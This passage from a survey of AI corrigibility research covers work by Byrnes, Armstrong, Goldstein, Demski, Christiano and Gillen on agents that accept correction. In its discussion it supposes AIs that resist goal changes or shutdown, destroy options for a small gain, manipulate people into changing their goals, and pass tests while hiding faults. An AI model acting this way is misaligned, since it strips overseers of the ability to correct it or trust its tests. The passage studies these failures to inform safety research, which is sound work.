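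The second argument is that an agent's outcome preferences will gradually override its other preferences. Byrnes thinks people who believe this often imagine an agent that grudgingly follows a rule while looking for loopholes. But someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend uses their intelligence to be one. If an agent sincerely wanted people to remain in control, its problem-solving would help keep them in control, and its designers wouldn't need a fragile exception.

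A reader of *Foom & Doom 2* objects that even a sincere agent will look for ways to satisfy all its preferences at once, and that others may see a loophole in what the agent considers a clever solution. Someone who hates picking up insects will happily get another person to do it. Similarly, an AI that is averse to killing people itself needn't build a successor that shares this aversion, whereas an AI that wants more people to live has a reason to pass that aim on.

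Byrnes answers that some preferences about what happens along the way will pass to successors. An agent that wants the world to keep a certain property, such as people being in control, will care about threats to that property from any machine. This is a good defence of his paperclip maker, but a weaker one for agents that judge only their own actions. Those agents have to recognise that their principal would reject building a successor.

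The third argument is that training selects whichever model gets the most reward, which in the limit will be a model that pursues only reward. Byrnes considers this a serious danger if developers base rewards only on what an AI visibly does, as he says they usually do. He thinks people acquire compassion and respect for norms from a different kind of reward, and he hopes to find out how to write one for AI, which nobody has yet done.

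Byrnes also thinks that a well-known argument for outcome preferences assumes its conclusion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, imagined a restaurant customer who keeps paying to swap one pizza for another and back again. This wastes money if the customer cares only about which pizza they end up with, but if they enjoy making the waiter run back and forth, the money buys them entertainment. After a reader objected that Yudkowsky never claimed advanced AI would care only about outcomes, Byrnes added a note saying he may have misread Yudkowsky.

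The institute's claim, however, also covers agents that care about more than outcomes. A strong enough interest in outcomes will put pressure on every other preference an agent has. Carlsmith thinks this is a better way to express the worry than abstract arguments about coherence. If designers teach an AI not to lie, it may find a way to seize power without lying. He expects this to be hardest to prevent when an AI has many easy routes to power, so he wants developers to limit those routes as well as shape what the AI wants.

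### How much the toy models show

A commenter on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* argues that the institute would need something like twenty papers to justify its confidence, each weakening the assumptions of the 2015 model and showing how agents could escape the impossibility results. Some later work does this. Thornley's First Theorem doesn't assume that agents maximise expected utility, and Hudson's construction is corrigible under stated assumptions. Neither result shows that a conduct-based agent must fail.

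Harms is also less certain than his colleagues at the institute. He dislikes the word "anti-natural" because it means only that corrigibility opposes the drives that most goals produce, and a property that opposes them can still be a simple concept. He doesn't know whether those drives would overpower an almost corrigible agent's tendency to become more corrigible, and he thinks researchers would have to test this.

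The sketch in *Consequentialism & corrigibility* has no mathematical model. One commenter urged Byrnes to imagine a toy environment and write down the "humans remain in control" score for it, since conflicts between the desired properties are easy to miss in a vague proposal. Byrnes replied that nobody knows how to formalise learned concepts of this kind, and that he meant only to rebut the claim that the approach was hopeless. He added that he had become somewhat more sceptical of this line of research. Without a formal model, nobody can show that the sketch shares the failures of the toy models or that it avoids them.

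### A concept that can change

Byrnes expects an AI to learn what "in control" means from books and videos, much as people do. When a plan would lead to a situation so strange that the concept's usual associations no longer fit together, the AI could give the plan a lower score or ask a person. He calls this an important open question, and he isn't sure that "the humans remain in control" is exactly the right concept even if an AI can learn it.

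A reader worried that the part of the agent that makes plans would learn to fool the part that recognises control. Byrnes answered with the example of Sally, who wants to save the rainforest. She would refuse a machine that made her falsely believe she had saved it, because she cares about the forest, not her belief. But she and her colleague Ahmed may disagree about whether moving every tree and animal to another planet would count as saving it. Similarly, an agent could sincerely want humans to be in control and still think that they are when they approve everything it recommends.

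Carlsmith argues that such differences needn't be disastrous. Two people may have slightly different concepts of honesty and still agree in every situation they meet. Likewise, an AI has to reject the dangerous options it will have, but it can be wrong about some strange hypothetical ones. He concedes that an unfamiliar concept makes it harder to predict what the AI will do, and that a mistake could matter far more than mislabelling a cat.

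Even a good match may not last. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes expects advanced AI to keep learning as it works, changing both the plans it can think of and the concepts it uses to understand the world. Carlsmith imagines an AI whose concept of lying depends on something like Newton's physics. Once the AI starts to think in terms of quantum mechanics, that concept may no longer apply as before.

The paperclip maker refuses to delete its second criterion because it can see that this would lower its score. It gets no such warning if the meaning of "in control" shifts gradually while it learns about something else. If it later checked its plans against the criterion, it would use the new meaning, and every plan could pass. Byrnes acknowledges that his argument doesn't cover an AI that stops being corrigible by accident.

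## Agents that treat their own goals and reasoning as possibly wrong

Byrnes's paperclip maker could notice a shift in its concept of control only if it could doubt the standard it was using. Soares and colleagues hoped for an agent that could doubt itself in this way. The obvious way to model such doubt is to make the agent uncertain about its utility function, but they didn't expect that to produce the agent they wanted.

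### Doubt that gets averaged away

An agent that is unsure of its goal usually has a list of candidate utility functions $U_1, U_2, \dots$ and picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$\sum_i P(U_i \mid e)\,U_i(a), \qquad \text{where } P(U_i \mid e) \propto P(e \mid U_i)\,P(U_i).$$

Here $e$ is what the agent has seen people do. This evidence can move probability from one candidate to another, but it can't add a candidate the designers left out. It also can't change $P(e \mid U_i)$, the rule for how people would behave if $U_i$ were right. If the designers got that rule wrong, the agent will misread attempts to correct it.

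Suppose an agent considers its plan equally likely to be good or bad. People complain about 90% of bad plans and 10% of good ones, but a programmer has swapped these figures in the agent's model. Each complaint then makes the agent more confident that the plan is good, and after three complaints it is 99.9% sure.

The designers might foresee such errors and have the agent assign a 1% probability to the figures being reversed, but this barely helps. The agent then has two main explanations for a complaint: the plan is good and the figures are right, or the plan is bad and the figures are reversed. Complaints are equally likely under both, so the odds between them stay at 99 to 1 however many people complain. The agent's confidence in its plan approaches 99%, and it goes ahead unless a mistake would be very harmful. The programmers could explain the error, but the agent would need a correct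 rule for interpreting explanations.

Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes the kind of doubt that designers would like an agent to have. The agent would see itself as its programmers see it, as an unfinished system that may contain errors. It would check with them before doing anything drastic, even if its own calculations strongly favoured the action. It would also accept that its formula for learning from them might be wrong, and would not treat that possibility as just another uncertainty to average over. Without this doubt, a sufficiently advanced agent might physically disassemble its programmers to learn everything it could from them, which is an extreme case of the problem of fully updated deference.

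The article suggests that a simple principle might underlie this attitude, which would be the same even if aliens were building the AI. An AI might learn the principle by imagining that it was building another AI and could make mistakes, then asking how it would want that AI to behave. But Arbital gives no formal version, and without one designers would have to rely on training and testing. An AI that seemed corrigible while less capable than people might apply the principle very differently once it became more intelligent. The article therefore treats the principle as a possible second line of defence, behind specific safeguards such as a suspend button.

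One reader asks whether an AI would be cautious if it started with a pessimistic prior, under which the right utility function probably rewards a small target and assigns minus a billion to everything else. The reader suspects that this would limit the AI to small steps until it knew more. But the caution would disappear once the AI became sure of its target, even if it was wrong.

### Caring about goals it may be given later

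Designers could instead have the agent care about goals that people might give it later. Armstrong argues that an agent needs some concern for these later goals if it is to build correctable successors. He imagines a paperclip maximiser that its operators will almost certainly turn into a staple maximiser. It can buy shares in a paperclip company, either ones it can never sell or ones it can later exchange for shares in a staple company. Or it can give the money to a subagent, either one that will always pursue paperclips or one that people can redirect. These are two versions of the same choice, so a rule about successors has to be a general rule about keeping options open.

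Armstrong then adds two destructive options. Where the table gives two values, the agent can still choose between them later.

| Option | Paperclip utility | Staple utility |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to paperclips | 100 | 0 |
| Stay flexible | 100 or 0 | 0 or 100 |
| Destroy the staple company and most of the world | 101 | −1,000,000 |
| Do similar damage but keep some options open | 101 or 0 | −1,000,000 or −999,000 |

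An agent that cares only about paperclips until someone changes its goal will destroy a staple company to gain one extra unit. Suppose the change is 99% likely, and we score each result by whichever goal the agent ends up with. Staying flexible has an expected score of 100, while destroying the company has one of about −990,000. Teaching the agent to value flexibility doesn't help, because destroying the company leaves it the widest range of outcomes. Armstrong concludes that unless extra options can lower expected utility, the agent must care at least a little about every utility function it might be given.

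In this example, a weight of just over one millionth on staples is enough to make the agent stay flexible. If the destructive option reduced staple utility by only 10, the weight would have to be above a tenth. Armstrong's result doesn't show how to choose these weights, and he warns that the boundaries of his model are unclear. If operators might tell the agent either to make staples or to destroy them, equal weights on those two goals would cancel out and leave it with no concern for staples. An agent that adds up its possible goals with fixed weights also has a single utility function again, which it has the usual reasons to protect.

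### Maximising across present and future goals

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has studied how people should make choices that change what they want, such as choosing a career. Simon Goldstein, who also co-wrote the shutdown-seeking proposal, applies Pettigrew's answer to AI. The agent judges each action by a weighted average of the utility function it has now and the one it will have afterwards:

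$$V_G(A) = \sum_s P(s \mid A)\,U_G(A,s), \qquad U_G(A,s) = \sum_i \alpha_{s,i}\,U_{s,i}(A,s).$$

Each state $s$ specifies what happens in the world and which utility functions the agent has. The agent's present utility function is $U_{s,0}$, its future one is $U_{s,1}$, and the $\alpha$ terms are their weights.

In Goldstein's example, an AI has made 500 paperclips, which it values at 1 each. If it keeps its current goal, it will make 500 more. If it accepts a new goal, it will make 500 staples and value them at 10 each. The average below gives both utility functions equal weight.

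| | Present function | Future function | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the paperclip goal | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Accept the staple goal | 500 | 5,000 | 2,750 |

An ordinary maximiser compares 1,000 with 500 and refuses the change, while the aggregating agent compares 1,000 with 2,750 and accepts it. Unlike the indifference methods designed for a shutdown button, this approach could apply to any change of goal, and people wouldn't have to switch the AI off first. Goldstein thinks this matters for an AI that runs a hospital or a power grid.

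The agent also has to trust people to install the goal they promised, and the new goal has to assign high enough values. If the new function valued staples at 1 each, accepting it would score only 500, so the agent would refuse. It accepts only if the new function values each staple at more than 3. Yet the scale of a utility function is arbitrary, so a staple maximiser would behave the same way at 1 or 10 per staple. Goldstein suggests starting AIs with "dull" utility functions so that later ones can offer higher values.

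This gives the agent a reason to seek goals that are easy to satisfy. Suppose it could make 1,000 paperclips, or give up 400 of them to change its own function so that each paperclip counted as 10. If it made the change, it would end up with 600 paperclips, worth 600 to its present function and 6,000 to its future one. The average is 3,300, compared with 1,000 if it left the function alone. If people were the only ones who could change the function, the agent would have a reason to manipulate them into doing so.

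Goldstein proposes two penalties. One gives less weight to functions that assign very high values. Let $\lambda$ be the weight on the present function and $X$ the value that the staple function would give to 500 staples. The agent is indifferent to the change when

$$\lambda \cdot 500 + (1-\lambda)X = 1{,}000, \quad\text{so}\quad \lambda = \frac{X-1{,}000}{X-500}.$$

The present function needs a weight of about 0.89 if $X$ is 5,000 and about 0.99 if $X$ is 50,000. Such weights remove the reward for pursuing extravagant goals, but they can't make the agent accept modest ones. If $X$ is below 1,000, both functions rate the change below 1,000, so no weighting makes it attractive. Pettigrew's own version gives future values less weight the more they differ from present ones, so an AI with a badly mistaken goal would give the least weight to the corrections it most needs.

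The other penalty is for effort. The agent uses the average only for actions that require less than some amount of computation, and judges all others by its present function. People can then allow or discourage a change of goal by making it easy or difficult. Elaborate manipulation would take too much effort to count as a route to a better goal. Goldstein acknowledges that the agent might try constant small manipulations instead, and that many easy steps can add up to a difficult one. He suggests combining the two penalties, so that even a slight penalty outweighs the small gain from each manipulation. People would also need to revise the effort threshold often, because a more capable AI might need less computation to manipulate someone.

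Aggregation doesn't fully give the agent the concern for later goals that Armstrong asks for. The agent counts only the goals it expects to have after acting, so it can exclude a goal by making sure it never acquires it. In Armstrong's example, staying flexible and accepting the staple goal scores 50 with equal weights. Destroying the staple company and blocking the change scores 101, because the present and future utility functions then both count only paperclips. The agent also never treats its old goal as a mistake. It gives up paperclips because staples score higher, and would do the same if paperclips had been the right goal.

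### Learning from feedback at every level

In the complaint example, people need to be able to tell the agent that it reads complaints backwards. In *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, Demski considers what kind of system could learn from such a remark. Designers can't write a perfect score for good behaviour, so they have a system learn what people want, but they can't write a perfect score for that learning either. He therefore proposes a system that can learn at every level: whether a plan is good, what complaints show about plans, how to work out what complaints show, and so on.

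People can comment on only a few of these levels, so what the system learns at one level has to carry over to others. The feedback may also be wrong, so people should be able to express doubt about it, and the system should be able to reinterpret it later. Demski also wants people to be able to call a way of thinking bad without describing its consequences.

A second layer that learns from people's examples to recognise dangerous hypotheses in the first could contain the same faults, and nothing would check it. Demski instead wants the hypotheses to judge one another and themselves. Ordinary Bayesian updating can remove a hypothesis that people reject, but it doesn't guarantee that the system will recognise similar ones, because the standard guarantees cover only predictions about observations.

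Self-judgement also makes updating much harder to define. How strongly the system believed a hypothesis could depend on how much it trusted that same hypothesis. A new observation would change its confidence in some hypotheses, which would then change their influence over others. Demski says in the discussion that it is "quite unclear" how this should work. One reader suggests a component that reads a log of the system's thoughts and modifies the system, including itself, but notes that the component might remove its own ability to make further improvements. Demski doesn't think this requirement would take many years to meet on its own, but meeting it together with all the others is difficult.

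A mathematical solution would still depend on people giving good feedback about abstract questions of method, where they often miss things that would be obvious in a concrete case. Demski's series *Pointing at Normativity* continues this work. *Legitimate Deliberation* (2025) has a similar aim. It asks what could make an AI's reasoning trustworthy rather than merely persuasive, and looks for a general idea of good reasoning that would include logical validity and coherent probabilities.

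### A doubt that must never go away

Gillen compares the original idea of corrigibility to rule utilitarianism in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*. An act utilitarian does whatever seems best in each case, while a rule utilitarian follows the rules that work best in general, even when breaking one seems better. If you fully trust your own judgement, breaking the rule in such cases is strictly better. A stable rule utilitarian must therefore stay unsure of some of their own reasoning while becoming confident about many other things.

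A corrigible agent faces the same problem with the rule that it should let people correct it. As it learns, it will find cases where disobeying looks better, and it needs a lasting reason not to trust that conclusion. Gillen notes that it is easy to write a toy prior that never updates on certain abstract beliefs. The complaint example has such a prior, because evidence never changes the relative odds of two explanations that predict the same observations. A larger permanent doubt, such as 10%, could make the agent ask before taking any action that would be disastrous if its reasoning were wrong.

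It is much harder to make a general reasoner keep doubting itself. Such an agent uses the same abilities to study the world and itself, and each success gives it evidence that its reasoning works. Designers would have to stop this evidence from weakening its doubt without stopping it from learning other things. Gillen thinks this is possible in principle but would be an impressive achievement in a realistic system. Designers would also have to get this right in advance, because they would rely on the agent's doubt to fix everything else.

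### Whether nearly corrigible is close enough

Christiano (2017), in a post also called *Corrigibility*, claims that a roughly corrigible agent tends to become more corrigible. An agent normally prefers successors that share its own preferences, so it passes on any mistakes in them. A corrigible agent prefers successors that share its overseer's preferences. Even if it knows these only approximately, it knows that she would want the approximation to improve. Many imperfect starting points would therefore lead towards the same result, and Christiano calls this set of starting points a "basin of attraction". If he is right, small mistakes in the agent's initial design would do little harm.

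Christiano admits that some small changes could still take an agent out of the basin, and that corrigibility learned in training could fail in unfamiliar conditions. He also distinguishes his agent from one that defers only to advance its overseer's long-term goals, since a slight disagreement about those goals could make that agent an adversary. He expects that an AI will find it fairly easy to predict whether people would object to being misled, and that this will become easier as AIs improve. Harms also expects a basin, because an almost corrigible agent wouldn't protect itself from creators who wanted to improve it.

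This argument works best for errors the agent can recognise by its own standards. An AI that knows it is unsure of its overseer's taste in music can ask her. But if it takes "what she prefers" to mean "what she says yes to", it will count getting more yeses as an improvement, and may then build successors that are better at getting them. Someone else has to notice the error, so the basin depends partly on how well people can test the AI.

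Gillen argues that testing will stop helping too soon. Developers test an AI while it has little control over events and hasn't thought much about itself, but they will rely on it after it has run many research projects, learned from them and helped redesign itself. He compares them to shipbuilders who can test a ship only on a lake but must promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Lake tests reveal leaks, but once the builders have fixed those, they learn little from more lake tests about how the ship would handle the storm.

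Suppose an AI has 100 faults, of which tests can reveal 80. If each round of testing and repair removes half of the remaining visible faults, probably none of the 80 will be left after ten rounds. The test results will look almost perfect, but the other 20 faults will still be there. Some repairs may also hide faults instead of removing them. Gillen says the easiest repair in machine learning is to train against the bad behaviour, which may only teach the AI to pass the test. If a quarter of the repairs hide faults this way, the number of hidden faults rises to about 40.

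Gillen takes his examples of hidden faults from human psychology. A person may have a desire they never think about until they can satisfy it, or follow a habit until they examine it and decide they don't endorse it. Someone might behave well by imagining what a mentor would say, but only while they think the mentor knows more than they do. An AI that learned to seek its overseer's approval in this way would ignore the overseer once it thought it knew better. Gillen expects the AI to be of limited help in finding such faults in advance, because it too would be guessing how it would behave in new conditions.

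### Replies to the argument about testing

One commenter on Gillen's post asks why the AI couldn't report a fault early, when it was noticeable but the AI still wanted help. Gillen grants that this could happen but thinks many changes of mind are too quick, as when someone realises they don't endorse a habit. The commenter replies that people often keep a habit long after rejecting it, and that people who lose their religion usually do so in stages. Gillen accepts the comparison, likening the developers to a pastor who tries to catch each doubt early, and agrees that this sometimes works. How much it would help depends on whether an AI changes gradually and reports the changes before it has a reason to hide them.

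Developers could also introduce new conditions slowly, train the AI on problems as they appear, and read the reasoning it writes out. Gillen replies that an AI able to do advanced research could also recognise a test. Its written reasoning might contain a few worrying but ambiguous thoughts, and developers would retrain it until those disappeared, without knowing whether they had removed the cause of the thoughts or only the evidence of it.

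Another commenter points out that shipbuilders can put damaged joints in warm seawater, get ten years of corrosion in about a month, and then test how strong the joints are. Safety engineering has many such methods, and AI developers may find their own. But the seawater test works because engineers understand how warmth speeds up corrosion. Gillen says that researchers don't yet have comparable knowledge of how training affects an AI's behaviour in very different conditions. The commenter thinks they could get it but doubts that they are on track to do so within five years.

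The same commenter argues that a good Bayesian agent would remain correctable. If people suddenly tried to shut it down for reasons it had given billion-to-one odds against, it should suspect that it had overlooked an explanation and look for new ones. That is a good answer when people's behaviour surprises the agent, but in the complaint example the agent expects people to complain about good plans, so further complaints give it no reason to look for another explanation. Gillen objects that such an agent still faces the problem of fully updated deference. The commenter replies that it is unreasonable to ask a rational agent for unlimited deference.

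One commenter says that the chance of a hidden fault depends on how many independent ways the AI's motives could be wrong from the start, and that a long list of events that could expose a fault doesn't show that the AI is likely to have one. If there are three such ways, each with a 10% chance of being present and escaping every test, the AI has a 73% chance of having no such fault. If there are twenty, the chance is 12%. Gillen estimates the number by imagining designs that would pass every test and then fail, and concludes that repeated testing and repair almost certainly won't produce lasting corrigibility. He admits that someone searching for faults may come up with too many implausible ones, and that his estimates rest on gut feeling.

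*AI Corrigibility Debate* is a discussion between Harms and Gillen, who both consider superintelligent AI an imminent extinction threat. Harms thinks corrigibility is the most plausible way to build it without losing control, while Gillen doubts that aiming for corrigibility would make an early attempt go better. Gillen does see one good outcome from the present approach, which is that developers might realise how poor they are at finding and fixing faults, pause, and look for designs they can understand. They would need to read an AI's beliefs and desires, and to know how much evidence it would require before replacing part of its own reasoning.
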